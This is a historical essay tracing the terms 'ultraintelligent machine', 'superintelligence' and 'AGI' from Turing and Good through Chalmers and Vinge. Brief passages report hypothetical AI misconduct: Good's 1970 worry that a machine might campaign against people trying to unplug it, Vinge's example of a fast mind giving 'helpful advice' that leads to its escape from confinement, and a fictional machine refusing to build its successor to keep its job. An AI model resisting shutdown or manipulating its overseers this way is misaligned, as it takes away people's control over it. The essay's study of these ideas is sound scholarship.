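# Ultraintelligent machine, superintelligence and AGI: where the terms came from and how their meanings changed

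## The three terms and the vocabulary they entered

"Ultraintelligent machine", "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) are names for machines that would match or exceed human thought. The British mathematician I. J. Good published the first term in 1965 for a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. "Superintelligence" was already in circulation when the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect far better than humans in nearly every field. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and a group of researchers chose the same term in 2002. It means a machine whose competence is broad rather than confined to one task, though writers disagree about how broad and how good that competence must be.

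For decades few people outside research and futurist circles used these words, and a loose definition did little harm. Money and law now depend on them. The contract between the AI company OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest shareholder, long contained a clause that would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), AGI in the contract meant a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The companies removed the clause in April 2026. Five months later President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order's definition, which appears in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new name the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had in US statute.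 That meaning is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, which would include a program that recommends films.

Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that even in this sense, AI companies do not share one definition. So "superintelligence has arrived" can be true in a government report and false in a research paper published the same month. To assess the claim, a reader needs to know whose definition is being used and what it was for.

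### Machines that think, before the three terms

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He wrote that relying on ordinary usage would turn the question into one for an opinion poll, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

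Typed questions let Turing cover almost any field of human endeavour while leaving out looks, voice and strength. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess position with a mate in one, and the sum of 34957 and 70764, which the witness gets wrong by 100 after half a minute. Turing may or may not have planted that error, but it suits a game in which a machine gains nothing by outdoing people and would give itself away by doing all arithmetic instantly and flawlessly.

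Turing accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet do it so differently from a person that it failed the test. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass. The test can therefore count in a machine's favour but hardly against it. He expected only modest success in about fifty years: an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes. At the end of the paper he hoped, more ambitiously, that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". He also predicted that by the end of the century usage would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

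The phrase "artificial intelligence" came five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It called for ten people to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire working on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Its seven topics included the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction, creativity and self-improvement. McCarthy and his colleagues included self-improvement because they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably work on improving itself.

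The proposal aimed to cover the whole of human thought but set no standard for judging whether a machine had reached it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2018) that the proposers introduced the phrase without explaining what human intelligence is. Colleagues adopted it just as casually. In an addendum of March 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were then writing programs to prove theorems and play chess, already classed a large part of their own work under the new term.

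Two decades later, Newell and Simon (1975) described what they called a physical symbol system in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture they published the following year. This is a machine that holds physical patterns (symbols), joins them into larger expressions, and runs processes that create, alter, copy and destroy those expressions. They hypothesised that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including a human, would prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to show general intelligence.

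Newell and Simon then defined general intelligent action as having "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its own ends and adapts to what the environment demands, within some limits of speed and complexity. "General" here refers to range. They measured intelligence by the ability to reach stated ends despite variation and difficulty, and they remarked that tasks of limited scope hide this because the builder can foresee all the variations. They did not specify the limits of speed and complexity, so a very slow machine and a very fast one could both satisfy the definition.

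In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, from "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has a mind. He accepted the weak view and argued against the strong one with a thought experiment that philosophers now call the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which shapes to hand out in response to the shapes he receives. The people outside regard the incoming sheets as a story and questions about it, and his sheets as answers, but he doesn't know this. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese.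 Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that a machine could pass Turing's test without understanding anything.

Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols mean. A defender can insist that the man's head contains a second subsystem that understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle thought this begged the question, because the only reason to believe in such a subsystem is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough for understanding. Better performance would therefore not settle it.

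Searle's distinction concerns whether a program understands, not how many tasks it can do or how well it does them. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as whether a restaurant customer who stormed out had eaten his burnt hamburger. If that program had really understood the story, it would have been strong AI, even if it was useless for anything else. On Searle's argument, a program that outperformed everyone at everything might still have no mind. Later writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, and the phrase has had both meanings since.

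### How "AI" came to mean single-purpose programs

While philosophers argued about minds, AI programs were becoming more specialized. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that the field advances largely by taking on one task after another, crudely at first and then with refinements. Game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis each developed separately, and one could write the history of AI in terms of the tasks that programs had mastered.

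Expert systems were the products that brought the name "AI" into business in the 1980s. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985), displayed on the wall of a computer museum, defines an expert system as a program that offers advice on a particular subject, much as a human expert might. The program holds hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if this is the case, then that follows", which its builders derive from conversations with human experts. The museum's exhibits could recommend a wine, diagnose a disease or haggle over a box of strawberries, and industry was using several hundred such systems. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* gives medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting as typical domains.

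Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, set the standard for these programs at "expert-level performance". This is a higher standard than Turing's in one respect, because a specialist is harder to match than an average person in conversation. But it applies only within the specialist's subject, so a program could meet it without bringing machines any closer to the breadth that the Dartmouth proposers had in mind.

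Some in the field regretted the change. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, recalled that AI had begun with the aim of building programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, but had since largely shifted its emphasis to highly specialised "performance programs". He believed that a return to general, humanlike competence was just beginning, and expected the new general programs to use the specialised ones as tools, as people do.

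In Brooks's account, by contrast, the field split into planning, computer vision, robotics and many other specialities because researchers went deep into sub-problems, and nobody mistook the sub-problem for the goal. Researchers spent years on simulated worlds of toy blocks because their tools allowed progress there on questions that mattered for human-level intelligence. "General intelligence has always been the goal", he wrote. He regarded AGI as a "spin off name" that had misled journalists into thinking that a push for human-level AI was new.

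The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Brooks describes what researchers wanted and Nilsson describes what they built. The public meaning of a word tends to follow what people can see and buy, and a company that bought "AI" in 1986 got a rule-based program that gave advice on one subject. Anyone who still meant the Dartmouth goal had to add a qualifier. The available ones were poor because "strong" was already associated with Searle's argument about minds and "general intelligent action" was tied to a particular theory of symbols. Goertzel, Legg and the research community that called itself AGI settled on their name in 2002 to fill that gap. Brooks is right that the goal was old, but his complaint about journalists is also evidence that "AI" alone no longer conveyed it by 2018.

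### Five questions for any definition

Turing, Newell and Simon, and the builders of expert systems all compared machines with people, and they meant different things by the comparison. Five questions bring out the differences, and they apply equally to the definitions of AGI and superintelligence that came later:

- Which humans are the standard of comparison?
- Over what range of tasks must the machine match or beat them?
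- By what margin?
- What kind of thing may qualify: one machine, a group, an enhanced brain?
- Who judges?

A modern chess program beats even the best human player by a wide margin, but it cannot add up a bill or respond to a request for a sonnet. It is a clear case of narrow AI, a system built for one task or a few. The range of tasks a machine can do and the margin by which it outperforms humans vary independently, so a definition that fixes only one of them can include machines it was not meant to cover. The choice of which humans to compare the machine with matters as much. A program that beats a beginner but loses to every club player "outperforms humans" only if the comparison is with beginners, and the wording of the OpenAI contract, as The Irish Times quoted it, does not specify which humans.

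Chess also shows why it matters what kind of thing is competing. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov devised "advanced chess", in which each human player consults a computer during the game. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* notes that the chess world came to call such pairs "centaurs". If a centaur plays better than any unaided person, the credit could go to the machine, the person, or the pair as a single intellect. Turing avoided this problem by allowing only digital computers in his game, after ruling out even a human being whom engineers had somehow grown from a single skin cell. The problem returns with Nilsson's programs, because a general program that gets its moves from a chess program has a wide range only if the chess program's skill counts as its own.

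The rules of chess determine when a king is in checkmate, but no such rule determines when a machine is generally competent, so someone has to judge. Turing left the decision to an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning. Searle would have accepted no verdict based on the answers alone. OpenAI and Microsoft for a time had an independent panel to declare that AGI had arrived, but according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), their April 2026 agreement removed the panel, and OpenAI now has no formal duty to announce AGI if it achieves it.

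## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing, used the term "ultraintelligent" for a machine that could think far better than any person. He argued that such a machine would design a better one, which would design a better one again, until human intelligence was far behind. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat describes Good as a mathematical prodigy whose chess brought him to Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. Good became Turing's chief statistician there, and the two talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological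 Singularity*, his original name was Isidore Jacob Gudak, and in 1965 he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He moved to Virginia Tech as a professor of statistics in 1967.

### From a book review to an explosion in science

Good's earliest remark on the subject is in a review of D. R. Hartree's book on calculating machines. Hartree had called the question of whether machines would ever think for themselves "exciting". Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, agreed, because a machine "so nearly human (or perhaps superhuman)" could become "a modern oracle". He thought a machine would probably overtake humans intellectually when it could do its own programming. He did not take the idea further, saying that such speculation would not suit the book's matter-of-fact style.

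Good did not yet describe one machine designing the next in the review, but he cited it in 1962 and 1965, both times beside his claim about an explosion, so he evidently regarded it as the start of the idea. Turing had similar ideas. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, quotes him in 1951 as expecting thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and at some stage to take control. Muehlhauser credits the mechanism of the intelligence explosion to a report Good published in 1959.

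*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) grew out of a lecture that Good gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. Most of it concerns the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would learn through reward to tell squares from circles, without anyone programming in what a square is. Good was lukewarm about the results so far. He listed having "selected a good name" first among Rosenblatt's main contributions, and wrote that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

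On the last page of the text, Good wrote that once engineers had designed a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could set it to designing an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

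Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a "critical size", so the period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He therefore valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

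In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a book he co-edited in 1962, Good explained how engineers might get to such a machine. He began by observing that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and that only about a million of those years produced anything human. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, even though a lizard cannot play draughts. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and "the baby Newton and better" only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

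Good based the estimate on an analogy between evolutionary time and engineering cost, and gave no calculation to support it. How long evolution took over a step may be a poor guide to how hard that step is for engineers. Programs of the period could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, as Good pointed out, but no one had built a machine with the abilities of a lizard.

In the 1962 chapter, Good predicted an "explosive development in science", by which he meant development far faster than any science had seen before. One of his co-editors added a bracketed note that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The co-editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one today, but the objection is sound, because machines could become much more intelligent without a matching increase in what they discover.

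Good also considered whether there would be one machine or many. Machines could exchange information much faster than the members of a human committee, who have to talk. If the links between them were tight enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He eventually wanted a single oracle under United Nations control, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he presumed the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves.

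### The definition and the argument of 1965

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) made the word "ultraintelligent" widely known. Good based the paper on talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. Virginia Tech's record of a reprint gives the volume's copyright year as 1965, while the online archive Gwern.net lists a scan of the same chapter under 1966. The text is the same, and the volume may have come out after its copyright year, which would explain the two dates.

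Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The comparison is with the cleverest individual in every intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid all mathematicians but wrote worse poetry than the best poet would not qualify. Good did not specify how large a margin counts as "far" or who would judge it. He also suggested that some whales might be ultraintelligent, having read that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one. He expected that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers working very closely together.

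His argument takes up one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's definition is stronger than his argument requires, because the argument depends only on the machine's skill at designing machines, not on its other intellectual abilities. In 1959 Good had asked only for a machine "good enough" to design a better one, which is enough for the argument. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin with a machine that designs machines brilliantly but writes poor poetry, and the first ultraintelligent machine might be a product of the explosion rather than its cause.

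Good's inference from "surpasses any person" to "could design even better machines" also has a gap, because he did not say what the new machines would be better than. If a thousand engineers spent ten years building the first ultraintelligent machine, it would by definition be a far better designer than any one of them, but not necessarily better than all of them working together. To design a machine better than itself, it would have to improve on their joint work.

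Good's 1962 remarks suggest the reply that a thousand linked copies of the machine would outperform a thousand engineers, since each copy would be better than each engineer and the copies would communicate faster. This reply works if copies are cheap, but Good expected the first machine to be exceedingly expensive. He estimated that simulating a brain would cost around a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. At that price, the intelligence explosion might not happen until hardware became cheaper.

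Even if the machine can design something better than itself, an intelligence explosion may not follow. If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. But if the first improvement is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine is still better than the one before, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. Good's premises are compatible with both series, so his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong.

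He had considered limits of this kind in 1962, suggesting that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He thought there were better explanations for why people are not more intelligent, such as the size of head a body can carry. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he considered it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses.

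### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher of mind David Chalmers restated the argument in *The Singularity* (2010) so that an opponent could see which claim to deny. By "singularity" he meant Good's intelligence explosion. He distinguished three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also called "superintelligence", is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's machine is at least an AI+, but his phrase "far surpass" is too vague to settle whether it would be an AI++.

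The reconstruction has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

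Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Searle's objection that a simulation would understand nothing does not affect this premise, because Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that produced superintelligent answers would transform the world even if it had no mind.

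Good argued for the second premise only briefly. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He added that if engineers could build such a machine, they could "fairly probably" build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, though he gave no basis for that figure.

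Good had relied on a price, but Chalmers argued from the method used to create AI. He called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation is not obviously extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Chalmers expected that one of them would produce AI, or that a simulated brain would help people find an extendible method that would. This is more persuasive than Good's doubling, though it makes the second premise depend on how people first reach human-level AI.

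The third premise is Good's own argument. Chalmers let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, and called the difference in intelligence between them δ. If every machine can create a successor that is better by at least δ, the series eventually reaches AI++. He suggested treating δ as a ratio, since otherwise an endless series of gains might still not reach AI++. Each step depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

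Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail is a series in which gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5. The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are near it, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the limit. He argued against diminishing returns by pointing out that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing helped design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

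The Turing example shows only that a small advantage can matter enormously at one moment. The proportionality thesis requires the same advantage to produce an equal gain in every later generation, even after the easier improvements have been made. Chalmers himself described diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious objection of this type. He argued that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

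The thesis can also be true on one scale and false on another. If machines score 100, 110 and 121 on some test, each improves on the last by 10 per cent. If the same machines are scored by the logarithms of those numbers, the percentage gains get smaller each time. Chalmers replied that the argument should use only measures that fit people's intuitive sense of how intelligent something is. This relies heavily on intuition when the systems are far beyond any that people have met.

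Chalmers therefore gave a second version that does not depend on general intelligence. It requires a capacity G for which more G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G. His example is programming ability, the skill Good had picked out in 1951. It also requires that some other capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rises along with G. If H does not keep up, the explosion produces ever better programmers that are no better at curing diseases. Chalmers regarded the strength of these correlations as an open question.

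The problem of the thousand engineers remains in this version, because Chalmers took AI₀ to be "us". If "us" means everyone who contributed to the first machine, that machine must be better than all of them together to start the series, but an AI+ in his sense only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent individual.

Chalmers concluded that there was at least a prima facie case for an intelligence explosion, and that the most likely obstacle was motivation. People might choose not to build such machines, or the machines might not want successors. Good had earlier mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

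### What quotations of the paper leave out

Later writers have mostly known Good's paper through the paragraph containing his definition. Vernor Vinge quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993, and Bostrom drew on it in his 2014 book. Chalmers quoted it only up to the statement that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", and put a full stop there. Good's sentence goes on to add the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

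The missing words make the prediction conditional. In them, Good expects people to learn from the machine how to control it, so it would have to be cooperative before anyone knew how to make it so. In 1959 he had proposed giving the machines the aim of serving human beings, which at least makes this the designers' task, but he did not explain in either text how they should do it.

Barrat observes that quotations usually leave out the paper's first sentence too: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not argue for this at length, but he wrote later in the paper that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely" and might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat links the sentence to the Cold War and to Good's experience with machines that had helped defeat Germany.

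Good used the definition to justify a very large expense. He cited an estimate by C. F. Carter that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would "by definition" be worth far more, and suggested a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, and mentioned that the human race might become redundant. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes before seeing the machine.

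All of this takes up about four of the roughly fifty pages before the references. Most of the paper is about how brains store memories and meanings, because Good believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a vast artificial neural network and its builders would need a theory of this. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a concept corresponds to an "assembly", a large group of neurons active together. Good added smaller groups, "subassemblies", which different assemblies can share and which stay active for a while after the assembly stops. In his theory, a person is conscious only of the active assembly, but the subassemblies it leaves behind make related assemblies more likely to become active next, which is how one thought brings back another.

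On this theory, the meaning of a statement is physically present in the subassemblies that remain active after someone has heard it. Good suggested measuring it with two probabilities for each assembly A. The first is the probability that A will be the next to dominate if the listener has been told that the statement is true, and the second is the probability if the listener has been told that it is false. The value for A is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, and the full set of these values is a first approximation to what the statement means to that listener. Negating the statement reverses the sign of every value, as it should.

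Good thought brains need meanings because meanings save space. Suppose people can express every proposition in a hundred sentences. A brain that stored sentences would need 10,000 links to associate one proposition with another, one for each pair of sentences, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one link. An ultraintelligent machine would have the same reason to store meanings. Good thought the network could learn them through reward and punishment, much as a child does, so the machine's designers would not have to solve the problems of semantics first.

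Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on his theory of subassemblies. Even if he was wrong about how brains store meanings, an ultraintelligent machine could still design better machines. Later writers who quoted only the famous paragraph therefore kept the whole argument but omitted its context, a research proposal for a particular kind of machine. Good called his own work speculative and offered no blueprint.

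### Good's forecasts and his change of mind

Good made a forecast in each of his three texts from 1959 to 1965. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain, if it came within a century at all, would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he considered it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. No such machine existed by 2000, but this doesn't refute his argument for an intelligence explosion, which is about what would happen after the first one was built.

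Good paid more attention to the dangers in his next paper on the subject, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970). He still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers. He also proposed "press-button peace", a scheme for international cooperation by computer. Good was not reassured by those who supposed that they could simply switch off a dangerous machine, because it might campaign against the "Ludditeniks" who wanted to unplug it and turn the public against them.

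Barrat reports that Good eventually reversed the claim in the first sentence of the 1965 paper. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who printed a passage from it. Writing in the third person, Good recalls his claim about "the survival of man" and says he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

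The evidence for this is one document, known through one writer, Barrat, who is not always reliable on details. He dates Good's work on the perceptron for IBM to 1960, although Good gave the lecture in 1958 and IBM printed it in 1959. He also gives a birth year of 1915, which does not fit his statement that Good was 92 when he died, shortly before a funeral in 2009. But he quotes the biography directly rather than relying on anyone's memory of it, and the two sentences it repeats from the 1965 paper match the original. His report is probably accurate, but the document itself would be better evidence.

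The reversal is also smaller than Barrat suggests. Barrat says he had always grouped Good with the optimists, but in 1959 Good had written about the possible extermination of the human race, and in 1965 he had written that it was uncertain whether an ultraintelligent machine's value would be positive or negative. In the lines Barrat prints, Good doesn't withdraw his argument for an intelligence explosion. He changed his view of the likely outcome because of rivalry between countries, which in 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle by joining together.

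## Vinge, the Extropians and Bostrom's first definition of superintelligence

By 1998, the people who had taken up Good's argument were using other words for his machine. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote of "superhuman intelligence" in 1993. Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, defined "superintelligence" in a draft of December 1997 and again in the version he published in 1998. Neither seems to have explained why he dropped "ultraintelligent". A likely reason is that Good had defined only a machine, while Vinge and Bostrom also wanted to include computer networks, improved human brains and people who had moved their minds onto computers.

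### The word before Vinge

The word "superintelligence" is much older than computers. Merriam-Webster's *superintelligence* dates the first known use of the noun to about 1822, and its *superintelligent* dates the adjective to 1845. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, examined the quotations in the Oxford English Dictionary and found that the one from 1822 is about providence and refers to God as "the Divine Superintelligence". From 1839 the word could also mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and from about 1876 simply great mental ability. In 1916 a writer used it to mock the Germans' belief in "their super-intelligence and their Kultur".

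None of these quotations is about a machine. Nerlich then searched a database of English-language news, where the earliest example was a 1977 review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*. In the novel, a newsman steers world events with the help of a self-aware artificial intelligence, and the reviewer praised Budrys's ability to "posit superintelligence" convincingly. A 1981 article used the word in its modern sense, twelve years before Vinge's essay. It discussed a coming debate on "creating superintelligence" and said that people would someday have to decide whether to build extremely intelligent machines. A news database leaves out most books and technical papers, so there may well be earlier examples about computers.

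Writers on computers in the 1960s had the idea of superintelligence, but the passages that later authors quote from them use other words for it. In 1966 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky wrote of "intellectually superior beings", in a passage that Scientific American has reprinted. The same year a writer named Cade described "intelligent machines having superhuman thinking ability" and predicted that nations would have to hand their decisions to such machines or be dominated by nations that did. Muehlhauser, who quotes Cade in his timeline, uses the phrase "machine superintelligence" in his headings for passages from Good, but in those passages Good wrote "ultraintelligent machine". Arthur C. Clarke's essay *The Mind of the Machine* quotes a book of the period that claimed a general-purpose computer "can think in every sense of the word", which leaves open whether computers could outthink people.

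Modern critics have also applied the word to older fiction. Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* describes the giant mechanical brain in Lionel Britton's play *Brain*, performed in London in 1930, as "an artificial superintelligence". A passage on the blog (Roughly) Daily calls an early J. D. Beresford novel "a novel about superintelligence". Both descriptions suit the stories, but they don't show that Britton or Beresford knew the word. Science fiction had its own term for people of a higher kind, "homo superior", which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces to Olaf Stapledon's 1935 novel *Odd John*.

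### Vinge's superhuman intelligence

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (also on the web as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*), an essay presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could happen in four ways: a computer might "wake up" with more than human intelligence, a large network and its users might do so together, people might become so closely connected to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

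Only the first of these is Good's machine. Vinge quoted Good's definition and argument at length, including the condition, which Chalmers left out, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. He thought Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that a machine like the one Good described would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

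Vinge called the event "the Singularity", a point at which "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The word came from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased him as saying that progress was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, the superhuman intellect was the essential part, and without it people would merely get more technology than they could absorb. But he did not define superhuman intelligence or say which humans it had to surpass, or at which tasks.

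Vinge divided superhuman intelligence into two kinds. He described the first, "weak superhumanity", in his reply to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology who had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely. A mind of this kind is no better than a human one, only faster. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the captors would be nearly two years for the prisoner, who would have plenty of time to work out some "helpful advice" that led to an escape. The second kind, "strong superhumanity", would be more than a faster human mind. Vinge found it hard to say what more, but he asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

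The prisoner example shows how much speed alone can do, if someone outside takes the prisoner's advice. Vinge's dog example is less conclusive, because it makes strong superhumanity easy to imagine without showing that it exists. A dog has no language for storing and combining ideas, so extra time gives it little to build on. People have language, writing and mathematics, and a human mind with enough time might reach anything a better mind could.

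Vinge thought the routes that involve people, which he called "intelligence amplification", were more likely to succeed first. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, five years before Kasparov's "advanced chess". If the person and the workstation count as one intellect, that intellect could already outscore nearly everyone on intelligence tests in 1993, so such tests would be a poor way to recognise superhuman intelligence.

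Vinge also used the word "superintelligence" in the essay, in the phrases "this 'fast thinking' form of superintelligence" and "speculations about superintelligence". He did not explain it, which suggests that he expected readers to understand it. His subject still had little academic standing. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risks from AI, reports that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. Rees later compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, the event in which some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven.

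### The Extropian mailing list

People who took Vinge seriously could find each other on the Extropian mailing list. Its members were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They took their name from "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. Muehlhauser dates the list to 1991 and says many of the ideas Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later developed in public came up there first.

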